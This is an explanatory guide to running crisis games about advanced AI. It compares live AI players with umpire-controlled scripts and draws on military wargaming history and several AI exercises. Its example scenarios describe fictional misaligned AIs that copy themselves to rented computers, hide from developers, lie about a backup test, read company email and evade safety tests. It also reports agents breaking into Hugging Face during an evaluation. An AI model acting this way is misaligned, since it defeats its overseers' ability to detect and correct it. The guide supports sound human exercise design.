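# Live AI player or umpire-controlled AI: choosing how to represent the AI in a crisis game

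## Crisis games and the two ways of running the AI

In a crisis game, people take assigned roles and make decisions in a fictional emergency that unfolds as they play. Armed forces have used wargames, which are closely related, for two centuries, and businesses, emergency services and aid organisations now run similar games. In a crisis game about advanced AI, players usually take the roles of government officials and AI company leaders, and the emergency involves an AI system that may be pursuing its own goals.

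A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. In a loss-of-control crisis, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The players may need several turns to work out whether they are in such a crisis.

A crisis game can represent its AI in two ways. A live AI player is a person or team, separate from the staff who run the game, who receives the AI's goals and chooses its actions to pursue them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs its exercise this way. With an umpire-controlled AI, the staff write the AI's actions beforehand or choose them during play, as RAND, an American research institute, did in its Robot Insurgency exercise. Almost nobody has compared the two methods directly in games about AI. The terms for comparing them come from military wargaming, and applying those terms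 to an AI rests on argument rather than direct evidence.

### Who sits where

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) adopts a definition of a wargame in which players' decisions shape events and those events shape their later decisions. By that definition, discussing a scenario is not a wargame if the players' choices don't affect what happens. Many crisis games are tabletop exercises, which are based on discussion. In the *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook*, the US Army War College's guide for its own staff, Markley (2015) describes players sitting at tables and talking through the issues, often in an order that a facilitator sets.

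The players usually sit in teams, which might represent the White House, an AI company and a foreign government. The people who run the game without playing in it are the control staff ("control" here means running the game, not control over an AI). The two most important control jobs are the umpire, who decides what the players' actions achieve, and the facilitator, who leads the discussion and keeps time. In a small game, one person often does both. Where teams have separate rooms, the NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* recommends at least one facilitator in each. A live AI player counts as a player, even if the other teams do not know that person's role.

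### How a turn passes

A turn starts with a briefing. In the cycle that the U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* lays out, the control staff send each team a scenario, a problem and a task. The team deliberates and sends back a sheet stating its move (the action it is attempting) and often its reasons. The umpire considers all the moves together and decides their results, which go into the next briefing.

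Suppose the first briefing tells an AI company that its newest model has been sending data to a server nobody recognises. The company's team decides to cut the model's network access that evening and keep quiet about it. The government team, which has heard only a rumour, decides to send inspectors. Whoever is acting for the AI decides that it will copy itself to rented computers before anyone can interfere. These three moves affect one another, so the umpire must decide whether the copy finished before the company cut the connection. The umpire rules that it did, but that it left a billing record. In the next briefing, the company learns that the model is offline, and the government team learns that its inspectors have found an odd invoice. Only the umpire and the person acting for the AI know that a copy exists.

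The Naval War College calls a game "closed" when each team learns only what it would realistically learn, and "open" when everyone has the same information. A game in which the AI hides its intentions must be at least partly closed.

The control staff can set the length of each turn in advance and skip quiet stretches, so that one turn covers a night and the next a month. They can also let the clock run, so that thirty minutes of play represents, for example, a day in the story. A running clock lets the staff collect decisions continuously, but the teams drift out of sync and the umpires may have to stop the game to catch up. Between or during turns, the staff may introduce an inject, which is a piece of news or an event that no player caused. After the last turn, the staff hold a debrief, in which they reveal what was hidden and everyone discusses what happened.

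This pattern dates back at least to the wargame that Georg Leopold von Reiswitz designed for the Prussian army in the 1810s, which Schuurman (2019) describes in *A Game of Contexts*. Two teams of officers sat in separate rooms, and an umpire told them the general situation, their forces and their mission. They handed over written orders each turn and discussed their decisions at the end.

### Three decisions about the AI

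It is easy to speak of "playing the AI" as if it were one job. It contains three decisions, and every game with an AI in it has to assign each of them to someone, whether or not the organisers notice that they are doing so:

- what the AI wants
- what it tries
- what its attempt achieves

In the example above, the AI aims to keep running without supervision, it tries to copy itself, and the copy succeeds but leaves a trace. The table shows who decides the aim, the action and the result under the two main forms of umpire-controlled AI and with a live AI player.

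| Decision | Live AI player | Fixed script | Umpire improvising |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI wants | Control staff, in the player's briefing | Control staff, before play | Control staff, before or during play |
| What it tries | The AI player, each turn | Control staff, before play | The umpire, during play |
| What its attempt achieves | The umpire | Control staff, in the script or by a ruling during play | The umpire |

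A script is a list of AI actions and injects that the staff write before play. A branching script includes alternatives that depend on what the players do. Scripts often combine the second and third decisions. For example, the inject "the model has copied itself to a data centre abroad" includes both an attempt and its success, so the players had no chance to prevent it.

When a live player takes the AI, only the decision in the middle row passes from the staff to the player. The staff normally still make the first decision, about the AI's aims, because they write the player's instructions. NATO advises that players must receive their goals and victory conditions unless the game exists partly to see what goals they will choose. An organiser could therefore let the player invent the AI's aims, but that is a separate choice from using a live player.

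The third decision also stays the same, as shown by a pair of games in Wnorowski (2022), in *Wargaming Practitioner's Guide*, written for the Polish armed forces. Both games use the same strategic scenario. In one, the facilitator improvises the opponent, RED. In the other, a second team of players is RED, although the facilitator still makes RED's opening move. The procedure for settling what the BLUE team achieves hardly changes. BLUE picks up to three capabilities to use in a turn and writes up to three arguments for why each will work. The controller, who is the umpire here, rejects any irrelevant arguments. BLUE then rolls two dice and needs at least 7, a chance of 58.3 per cent, but each remaining argument lowers the target by one. With three accepted arguments, BLUE needs at least 4, a chance of about 92 per cent.

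In the second version, the RED players can also object to a BLUE move. They can offer up to three arguments against it, and each one that the controller accepts cancels one of BLUE's arguments. If the controller rejects an objection, RED loses one of the cards that allow it to object. A live opponent can therefore have a say in the third decision as well as a vote in the second, though the controller still decides which objections count.

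This limits what a live AI player can bring to a game. A player may think of a brilliant way for the AI to deceive its developers, but it will fail if the umpire believes that AI systems can't deceive people. Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in wargame validity, has argued that the person who decides results is the dominant player in any game, however neutral the role sounds. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applies this argument to AI systems that grade other AI systems. It applies at least as well to an umpire ruling on an imaginary AI, since the umpire's opinion of what AI can do determines what the AI can do in the game. An umpire who improvises the AI's moves has even more influence, both choosing what the AI attempts and ruling on it, with no AI player to object that the ruling is unfair.

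### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

Adjudication is the military term for deciding the result of a move. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes its kinds mainly by how far rules bind the umpire. In rigid adjudication, predetermined rules, data and procedures settle the result. In free adjudication, the umpire settles it by professional judgement and experience. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts with the rules but may modify or overrule their result. In consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on the result together, so a live AI player would help decide it. The U.S. Naval War College compares rigid adjudication to chess and free adjudication to judging an art show.

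When the AI tries to copy itself, a rigid umpire might look up the model's level of access and the company's level of monitoring in a table, find a 30 per cent chance of success, and roll dice. A semi-rigid umpire finds the same 30 per cent, but lowers it to 10 because the company has just tightened its network rules. A free umpire thinks it over, perhaps asks a security expert, and announces that the attempt succeeded.

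The rigid kind came first. Reiswitz's original game already had combat rules and an umpire who could forbid unrealistic moves. In 1824 his son replaced the game board with a topographical map and added dice, with tables that converted each throw into losses depending on the troops, range and terrain. The Prussian army adopted this *Kriegsspiel* ("wargame"), and officers refined its rules for decades.

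By the 1870s some of them were fed up with it. Schuurman describes how Jacob Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in the war against France, objected in 1873 that the rules trapped the umpire in a mechanical pattern, and that calculating losses slowed the game without making it much more realistic. In one of his examples, three platoons attack two well-placed platoons across open ground. The attackers could lose a third of their men on the way, arrive equal in number to the defenders, and still have a good chance of winning on the dice. Meckel pointed out that real troops would have lost heart long before that. He proposed keeping the dice but having the umpire reassess the odds after each round of fighting, which is roughly what people now call semi-rigid adjudication. This probably made the results more believable, but it almost certainly made the game even slower.

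Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior staff officer, went much further in 1876 and dropped the dice, the tables and the detailed rules. His model was the staff ride, an exercise in which officers commanded imaginary troops over real countryside. An umpire decided the outcome of each battle as he saw fit, but had to justify his decisions in the discussion afterwards.

The old Kriegsspiel and this free version seem to have carried on side by side, as they do today, although the usual story is that the free version replaced the old one. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected eighteen Prussian rulesets from between 1824 and 1903 and found that dice remained central after 1875. Only a very small number of rulesets did without them. This is good evidence against a clean replacement, but a collection of printed rules is likely to miss officers who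 had stopped using rules, and Verdy's own book is not among the eighteen.

Crisis games about AI seem likely to lean towards free adjudication. The Naval War College often uses it for operational and strategic games because they depend heavily on expert judgement. Military adjudication tables can draw on historical or engineering data, but there is hardly any comparable record of how often a misaligned AI persuades a minister.

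Free adjudication is less consistent than semi-rigid adjudication, in which the judge starts from a rulebook number. Epstein measured the difference in an exercise about the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the seven roles was the next generation of AI agents, all the roles followed a fixed script, and there were no human umpires. Epstein had AI judges rule twice on the same 378 actions from nine games, with the same die rolls each time. Between 3 and 6 per cent of the outcomes changed under semi-rigid adjudication, compared with 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. One would expect a judge who starts from a rulebook number to vary less. The figures measure only consistency, and a rulebook can be consistently wrong, as in the case of Meckel's platoons. The figures may also be quite different for human umpires.

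### One-sided and two-sided games

Adjudication concerns the third decision, and military gamers have another pair of terms for the second, which is what the opponent tries. In a one-sided game, as Markley defines it, the players may form one team or several but generally examine a single perspective, and a control group supplies the opposition through scripted injects. Some gamers call a game "1½-sided" if the control group makes up the injects during play, in response to the problems the players are facing. In a two-sided game, opposing teams of players respond to each other's decisions, and a control group adjudicates between them.

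These match the three columns of the table. A fixed script makes the AI's part of the game one-sided, an improvising umpire makes it 1½-sided, and a live AI player makes it two-sided. Wnorowski's two versions are a 1½-sided game and a two-sided game. The terms fit AI crises a little loosely because the human teams rarely form a single side. A government and an AI company may distrust each other as much as either distrusts the AI, so by a strict count the game is many-sided even before the AI acts. The choice of method depends on whether the AI is a side with its own player.

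The two methods also differ in purpose. The U.S. Naval War College describes one-sided games in which the control staff represent some of an opponent's actions without trying to win, and says this design serves mainly to help participants learn. A live player normally does try to win. The methods can overlap, though. NATO Allied Command Transformation points out that the opposing team in many wargames works partly or wholly under the game director's instructions, so that the game meets its objectives. A live AI player whom the staff tell not to escape before a set time is similarly somewhere between the two methods.

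Organisers can use five criteria to decide whether to give the second decision to a player or keep it with the staff. Adaptation is how well the AI's actions respond to what the other players do. Surprise is whether the AI does things that the people in the room did not expect. Repeatability is how consistent the organisers can keep the AI's behaviour from one run, or complete playing of the game, to the next. Workload is the staff, time and preparation that each method requires. Learning is the knowledge or skills the players gain from the game.

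## How a game with a live AI player is run

A live AI player adds several jobs to the ordinary cycle of briefings, moves and rulings. The organisers choose who will play the AI and decide its goals. During play, they need a way for the AI player to act without the other teams noticing, an umpire to rule on those hidden actions, and a schedule for making the AI more capable. At the end, someone has to tell everyone what the AI was trying to do.

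Most of the evidence on how to do these jobs comes from accounts by people who played in such games. They describe the set-up well but say much less about what can go wrong for an AI player. Many of the warnings are therefore based on reasoning rather than reported experience.

### Steven Adler's session

In June 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described playing the AI in one of the AI Futures Project's exercises. The exercise follows *AI 2027*, the group's forecast of how AI could speed up its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The forecast has two endings, one disastrous for humanity, and the exercise gives players a chance to reach a different outcome.

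Twelve people took part, seated around one conference table. Adler sat opposite the players acting as the US President and the President's Chief of Staff, and next to a man who represented the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the AI Futures Project guided the game. AI progress followed the forecast while the players pursued their characters' goals, drawing on what they knew about AI and national security. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

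Adler first had to roll dice to determine the AI's values. The AI he rolled wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if it couldn't have both. Each round, it became more capable, including at training even more powerful AI systems.

### One player or a team

A single AI player is the simplest arrangement. One person can change plans without consulting anyone and has no teammates to whisper to, but the role is demanding. *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes two games of an earlier exercise by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. One person played all the AIs in each game, and Mowshowitz, who played the head of OpenAI, thought playing the AIs looked like the most challenging role.

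Part of the difficulty is that "the AI" may be millions of copies to which different people have given different instructions. Another AI Futures game dealt with this by concentrating on the most powerful factions. Its world in principle contained thousands or millions of AI factions of similar ability, but the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. OpenAI's AIs, which all had essentially the same system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model), made up about 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and at one point slightly more than half. The AI player could therefore focus on one to four main factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble or raise the alarm. Factions with different system prompts often came into conflict. When a power struggle broke out inside a US lab, it mattered who physically controlled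 the computers and who wrote the prompt.

One player can reasonably represent all the copies of a model if their goals come mainly from training, because the copies then have roughly the same goals. If their goals come mainly from the instructions each copy receives, even four factions may be far too few. Nobody can settle this question for an organiser, but the organiser should notice which source of goals the game assumes.

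An AI player who has to represent too many copies of the AI will probably start treating them as one mind. One sign is that the copy advising the White House knows what the copy in the laboratory learned an hour ago, and nobody asks how. Another is that two AIs come into conflict and the player simply announces who won. It would help if the umpire kept a list of the main factions, with each one's operator, instructions and share of computing power, and asked how any message between them travelled. If two factions start to bargain or fight seriously, a second player can take over one of them.

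A team can share the job of playing the AI from the start. D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, a game about the AI race that he tested in Berkeley, had about 40 players and lasted three rounds. Three people played OpenAI, three played the US government, and three played a team called "The AI". The playtesters were unsure whether this team represented a superintelligent AI acting on its own behalf or people misusing a powerful AI whose safeguards they had broken.

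Those are very different opponents. An AI acting for itself might hide from its own developer and want more computing power. Criminals using an AI might want money, and the police can arrest them. A team that hasn't decided which one it is playing will propose moves that no single actor would make, and the other teams won't know whether to call the police or cut the power. Phoenix needed a game people could learn very quickly, which may explain the gap in the instructions. A single player given equally vague instructions would probably pick an interpretation within a minute and stick to it, but three people can hold three interpretations for a whole round. One sentence in the briefing would fix this: "You are the model itself, and no human is directing you." If the organisers also want human criminals, another team can play them.

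A group can play the AI together. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* introduced a roleplaying game, *The Treacherous Turn*, in which all the players jointly act as one misaligned AI and a game master controls the humans who oppose it. The players can plot aloud because none of them plays a human. An AI team in a crisis game can't, so it needs its own room or at least a private chat channel. An organiser could also let an online audience play the AI, on the theory that a crowd working in parallel can do more thinking per round than any human team, but someone would still have to choose among the crowd's suggestions.

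For a dozen players, one AI player with a second in reserve seems about right. For forty, a team of two or three makes sense if one of them has the final say on what the AI does.

The choice of who plays the AI also matters. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame*, a 2025 adaptation of the AI Futures exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, assigned roles according to what people already knew. The organisers concluded that the game was only as good as the players' ability to see the world as their characters would. *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a set of course slides, lists mismatching players and roles as a common design mistake, and recommends matching expertise to the role and explaining its constraints clearly. Nobody has experience of being an AI, so the person playing one relies more on that explanation and needs to be told, for example, that the AI can read every email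 on a server in seconds but cannot walk out of the building.

### Setting the AI's goals

The organisers can choose the AI's goals or roll dice to select them. In the AI Futures exercises, the possible results include aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Because the organisers write the list, a roll can only produce goals they have thought of.

Dice keep the other players unsure what they are facing, as long as they don't see the result of the roll. Players who know they have come to a game about a rogue AI will distrust it from the opening briefing, which real officials might not do. If the AI could be aligned, treating it as an enemy may be a mistake.

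The disadvantage is that one roll can matter more than everything that happens afterwards. Mowshowitz's game ended well, and he attributed this to the roll, which had given the AIs close to ideal values. The players had agreed to pause AI development by the end, but he thought the pause was too loose to work and expected that the game would have ended badly with misaligned AIs. If two faces of a six-sided die give an aligned AI, one game in three will have no misaligned AI. That is fine if the players are there to practise judging whether an AI is trustworthy. If they are there to practise responding to a loss of control, the organiser should roll only among kinds of misalignment.

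Adler's result was easy to play because it ranked two goals. The AI could behave well most of the time, and he knew exactly when it should stop doing so. Ranked goals can also make an AI hard to catch. In another AI Futures game, the AI sought power but observed some ethical limits and wanted to follow its developer's published rules. The players used OpenAI's real rules for this. The US companies' safety tests missed the misalignment because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would not have shown. The AI player therefore needs a short list of goals in order of priority and a note of anything the AI refuses to do.

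A player with vague goals may start to play for entertainment. By the fourth hour everyone is tired, and seizing a missile base will get a better reaction than helping the Treasury with routine work. Yet helping may be the better strategy. Mowshowitz concluded from his game that people will hand decisions to AIs that merely appear helpful and aligned, because each fears that rivals will do so first. The umpire can spot a player who is playing for entertainment when the AI's moves become more dramatic but bring it no closer to its goals. A strange move alone is not a bad sign, since AI players sometimes find strategies that nobody expected. The umpire can ask the player in private which goal the move serves, because a player who is pursuing the goals will have an answer ready.

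### Acting openly and in secret

A live AI player can act both openly and in secret, sometimes in the same round. Its open actions are the work that people use the AI for, such as answering questions, writing software and advising ministers. It acts in secret when its goals require something its users would not allow. For example, if a company asks its model to check the network for weaknesses, the AI player might announce that it has found and repaired two, and disclose a third only in a note to the umpire.

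At the start of the game, when the AI is still weak, the AI player may have nothing to do. None of the published accounts describes an idle AI player, but other roles in the same games have had this problem. The player who represented NATO and America's allies in Mowshowitz's game kept joking about their irrelevance. Phoenix's game originally included the European Union, whose players apparently found little to do. The three people who played the public in *The Endgame* spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then tried to overthrow the US government.

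An AI player could easily get bored. The early sign is silence, and a later one is a sudden attempt at world domination in the second round. In one possible design, the AI players only watch at first and gain powers as the companies release better models. This is realistic if the story begins before any AI can act on its own, but with 30-minute rounds it could leave them watching for an hour. An organiser can avoid this by starting the story later. One variant of the AI Futures exercise begins about nine months before superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

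Making the AI available to every team through the open channel is also a good way to give the AI player something to do in the first round, because every team can use an adviser. In AI Futures games, the AI could win through persuasion quite early, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Beyond a certain level of capability, everyone with real power needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited any conflict between the humans. Real AIs may turn out to be less persuasive.

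A live AI player also sits in front of the people the AI is deceiving. Adler had the President across the table. People notice who writes the longest note, who keeps going over to the umpire and who looks pleased when the news is bad. How often this spoils a game is unknown, but it is a plausible problem. The sign that it has happened is a precaution that nothing in the story explains, such as a team ordering a shutdown just after the AI player has had a long talk with the umpire. The facilitator can check by asking what the team's characters have actually seen. A clue from the story, such as a suspicious invoice, is a good reason for the order. If the team is only reacting to the AI player's smirk, the facilitator should ask them to find another reason or withdraw the order.

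It is better to prevent the leak. If every team hands in a note at the same moment, including teams with nothing secret to report, the AI player's note won't attract attention. The AI player can also sit in another room and communicate by text. This is less dramatic than having the AI at the table, but it may well be more realistic, because most people who consult an AI do so by typing.

### Passing moves to the umpire

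Players should submit secret moves to the umpire in writing, and the umpire should consider them together with everyone else's, because handling each move as it arrived would give the fastest writer an unfair advantage. In Contrary Research's five-team game about the AI race, the teams discuss and negotiate, then submit their decisions privately, and a game master (here an AI program) processes all of them at once.

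*Wargaming for Security Analysis* suggests a simple exchange for opposed moves. A player states an action and argues why it should work, someone else explains why it might fail, and then the umpire decides the result and updates the situation. When a move is secret, the players who would normally object don't know about it, so the umpire has to supply the objection or ask a member of the control staff who knows about computer security to do it. Otherwise the AI's secret moves will face less opposition than other players' moves.

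The AI player can make this easier by giving the umpire a little more than the action itself. For the AI that copied itself to rented computers, the note might read:

- **Which AI:** the model on the company's own servers
- **Action:** copy itself to rented computers tonight
- **Goal:** keep running without supervision
- **Why it should work:** it already has access to the company's payment system
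- **What could give it away:** the bill

The last line is the most useful to the umpire, who can turn it into a clue for the other teams. The umpire then privately tells the AI player what the AI would know about the result, which may be less than the whole truth. For example, if an accountant has spotted the bill and told the police, the AI player shouldn't hear about it until the AI could have found out.

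The number of moves also needs a limit. *The Endgame* set no explicit limit on what a team could do in a turn, so players were restricted mainly by their imaginations and by what the game master would accept, which they couldn't easily predict. If twelve players each submit two moves and the umpire has ten minutes to rule on them, that leaves 25 seconds per move. One player who had tried two such AI games wished creative strategies got faithful responses, and felt that the game master's hurried rulings had limited both games. One new secret move per round, plus an update on any still under way, is probably as much as a single umpire can judge with care.

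In the course slides, the sign of weak adjudication is results that feel arbitrary or automatic. With a hidden AI, the other players may never see enough to notice this, so the umpire should keep a tally of which secret moves succeed and which fail. If every secret move succeeds, the human teams have effectively no influence on the game, and if nearly every one fails, the AI player will learn to stop trying. Either pattern may be correct for a particular AI at a particular moment, but over several rounds it is more likely to reflect the umpire's habits.

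### Raising the AI's capability

Adler's AI gained abilities every round, and their order can matter a great deal. Mowshowitz noticed that assumptions about technical progress had a big effect on his game, especially the timing of abilities such as superhuman persuasion. An umpire who decides this during the third round largely decides the ending, so it is fairer to write the schedule before play. The umpire can still adjust it later if a team pauses its research or loses a data centre.

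For a four-round game, such a schedule might look like this:

| Round | What the AI can newly do | What the other teams learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete a week's software work alone | Everyone sees the product announcement |
| 2 | Run most of the company's AI research under supervision | Only the company sees the results |
| 3 | Win over most officials in a long conversation | Nothing, unless a team decides to test for it |
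| 4 | Design and train its own successor | The company sees its research speed up |

The AI player may want to hide the information in the right-hand column. For example, an AI that has become very persuasive may prefer to seem no better than last month's model, and the other teams can find out only if they use a move to test it.

Teams also need to know what the AI can do for them. In Sentient Futures' game, which doesn't list an AI player among its roles, the organisers announced after the second round that US companies had developed artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Several teams were confused about how this differed from narrower tools, and tried to use AI made for one purpose for something quite different. A live AI player could answer teams' questions, but might answer them wrongly. Organisers can spot this problem when the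 AI player and the umpire give different answers about the same ability. Giving both of them a written list of the AI's current abilities, and the other teams a public version, should prevent most of this confusion.

Adding an ability to the AI's list doesn't make the person playing it any cleverer. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence could probably have improved on all his plans. A player who is still using the same tactics in the last round as in the first needs help from the umpire. The AI can also become unstoppable halfway through, leaving the human teams with nothing useful to do in the last rounds. If the organisers expect this, they should end play soon after it happens and use the remaining time for the debrief.

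### Revealing the goals

Before the AI player reveals anything, each team should write down what it thinks the AI wanted and when it reached that view, because after the reveal many people will remember having suspected the truth all along, even if they hadn't.

The AI player then reads out the goals, and the umpire goes through the secret notes round by round, explaining which moves failed and which clues the teams missed. A group that skips this can easily draw the wrong lesson. Mowshowitz's group reached a good ending, and they could have credited their own decisions if they hadn't learned about the die roll. Mowshowitz knew the roll and came away with a stronger sense of how readily people decide to trust AIs and accept that everything is lost if the AIs are misaligned.

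Sometimes the game ends before its outcome is clear. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which the AI openly went rogue and the players shut down AI systems around the world. It took them a few months of game time to do this properly, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else. If a live player has been running the AI, the group can ask that player what the AI planned to do next, then decide whether the plan would have worked.

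The AI player's answer may not be reliable, because it is tempting to present a lucky accident as part of a plan, particularly to players who have just lost. If the plan doesn't appear in any of the notes, the AI player probably thought of it afterwards.

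## How a game with an umpire-controlled AI is run

The control staff choose the AI's actions, so no player has to pass secret notes or hide their reactions from the President. The organiser mainly has to decide how many of the AI's actions to settle before the players arrive. A fixed script settles all of them and a branching script settles many, while an umpire who improvises may start with only a page on the AI's goals.

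RAND has published a detailed account of an AI game that used a fixed script. The people who run Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, have described how they improvise. The branching script below is an invented example. The case against umpires comes from military wargaming, and only argument supports applying it to AI.

### A fixed script

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation from its players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who had called the meeting. This role lets the facilitator hurry people along or change the subject without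 leaving the story.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a massive cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, then discuss who might have done it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

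The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate with the committee, and nobody knows their motives. The players review their earlier advice and decide what to recommend now.

In Robot Insurgency, the players' decisions in the first turn don't seem to affect the second. Smith and colleagues describe no umpire, no rulings and no alternative version of the second briefing. Whether a committee wanted to shut down every vulnerable network or wait for better intelligence, it would learn a week later that the agents were everywhere. The players return to their decisions only in discussion, when the facilitator asks them to reassess. By the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, this makes Robot Insurgency a discussion of a scenario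 rather than a wargame.

The fixed script suited RAND's purpose. The researchers wanted to learn what information, powers and plans officials would turn to in such a crisis, so it helped that every group faced the same one, apart from small changes between runs. The groups differed a great deal. Between 11 and 14 people played in each run, 50 in all, and 17 of them were current or former government officials. In the first run 12 of the 14 players were analysts, while in the fourth all 11 were officials. A fixed script works well with such varied groups because the AI does the same things whether the players are former cabinet members or junior researchers.

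Before play, the staff write the briefings, the options that the players' fictional advisers will put to them, and the facilitator's questions. During play, the facilitator decides only how long to spend on each topic and which answers to press. The only other room for improvisation is in the expert's replies to players. If a player asks whether the agents have attacked any hospitals, the expert's answer becomes a fact about the AI, so the expert needs a page of background facts and permission to say "we don't know yet".

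Live players can still play the human opponents when the AI is scripted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The scenario later included signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. Some participants played US agencies and others played foreign states such as China, but apparently no one played the AI.

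The obvious danger of a fixed script is that players will discover their decisions don't matter. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) catalogued how military wargames fail, drawing largely on their own experience. They warn that players who feel they have no control become frustrated and behave much like bored ones, stirring up trouble or dropping out of their roles. In a two-turn game, this is most likely at the start of the second turn, when a player who spent half an hour arranging a nationwide shutdown asks what became of it. The staff should have a one-sentence explanation ready for each obvious decision, such as "The order went out on Tuesday, but by then the agents were running abroad." A facilitator who improvises one may well contradict the briefing.

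Skipping a week makes the problem worse. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues include as an appendix, Robert Rubel of the U.S. Naval War College points out that when the staff jump ahead, they have to assume many of the decisions players would have made in the meantime. The game then becomes a story told by the umpires. A real Principals Committee would probably meet every day during the week that Robot Insurgency skips.

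A script can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Rubel recalls a large student game in which the players commanding the air forces kept complaining about their results. After a lot of digging, the staff found that their computer model made aircraft only 25 per cent effective at night, a figure somebody had entered years before night-vision goggles arrived. Scripts about AI probably go out of date much faster than tables about aircraft, so somebody should reread every line about what the AI can and can't do shortly before each run.

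### A branching script

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, compare exercises with predetermined outcomes to a Choose Your Own Adventure story, in which the reader picks from a list of actions and turns to the matching page. A branching script works the same way, except that players in a crisis game don't see the list and can do something the script doesn't cover.

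Take the AI that copied itself to rented computers and left a billing record. The company has disconnected the original model from the network but can still question it in the laboratory. The copy can still read the company's email. Its goal is to keep running without supervision, and it would rather hide than fight. The staff might write three triggers:

| Trigger | What the AI does | What the players could notice |
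|---|---|---|
| The company asks the original model about the strange invoice | The model replies that it was testing a backup | Nobody at the company ordered a test |
| The company asks the rental firm for its customer records | The copy moves to a second rental firm | A second invoice arrives |
| The company emails the government about a possible copy | The copy stops all visible activity for one turn | The activity stopped minutes after the email |

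Suppose the company's team questions the model, hears about the backup and believes it. The government's inspectors don't, and they check the test schedule. The company then emails the government in a panic, the copy reads the message, and all activity stops. Half the players will probably conclude that the crisis is over. If the company had telephoned instead, the copy would have carried on as before, and the umpire can point this out in the debrief.

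The word "emails" matters in the example. If the trigger were only that the company informs the government, the copy would react even to a conversation in a car park that it had no way of knowing about. Each trigger has to be something the AI could find out about, and the staff should write down how it finds out.

They also need a default action for turns when nobody sets off a trigger, and an order of priority for turns when the players set off two. In this case hiding takes priority over moving, because moving creates another invoice. During play, the umpire decides whether a trigger has occurred and whether the AI's action succeeds. It is best to write the action as an attempt, such as "the copy tries to move to a second firm", so that a team that has already warned the other rental firms has a chance of stopping it.

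Sooner or later, players will do something the script doesn't cover, such as persuading the rental firm to freeze the account. It is better for the umpire to go back to the AI's goals, work out what it would do without money, and improvise from there. An umpire in a hurry will be tempted to use the nearest branch instead and move the copy to a second firm, even though the AI can no longer pay for one.

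Writing more branches is of limited help because the number of briefings grows quickly. If each turn can lead to three different situations and the branches never rejoin, a four-turn game needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 briefings, of which the players will hear four. Scriptwriters can save work by letting branches rejoin, but if every branch rejoins immediately, the script is effectively fixed. Triggers that can go off in any turn, like those in the table, avoid most of this growth.

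A prepared action can also take effect when it no longer makes sense. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports a talk by the political scientist Reid Pauly on Cold War games that included senior officials. Players rarely used nuclear weapons, but in one exception the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency. The strike went into the game without the team having the chance to give the order. An audience member thought the control staff should have asked the team first, because drafting a contingent order is much easier than giving it.

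Every line in a branching script is a contingent order that the staff may have written weeks earlier. When a player sets off a trigger, the umpire should consider whether the AI, given its goals, would still act as scripted. The same applies to standing orders from the human teams. If the government team has written "if the model spreads, cut power to the data centre", the umpire should ask the team whether it still wants to do so now that a hospital depends on the same supply.

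### Real incidents as source material

Scriptwriters have to guess what a misaligned AI would do, but they can base part of a script on a documented incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. A scriptwriter inventing a rogue AI would probably have started with something more dramatic, such as a secret plot to seize power. Players may take longer to decide whether a test that spills over into another company's computers is a crisis.

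The useful parts of an incident are the AI's apparent goal, the organisations involved, the order in which people found out and what they wrongly believed in the meantime. The script doesn't need the method of the break-in. A minister deciding whether to phone the company needs to know only that its test system has got into another firm's computers and that the company says the test is over. Leaving out the method also means that a participant who forwards the script does no harm.

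The staff should change the names, the target and at least one fact that affects the ending. Otherwise, players who followed the news will play from memory.

A single real incident, such as a break-in, shows that something can happen, but an umpire can't use it to decide whether the next attempt should have a 10 or a 60 per cent chance of success. And people can document only the incidents they discover, so a script based entirely on real cases will over-represent AIs that got caught.

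### An AI that the umpire improvises

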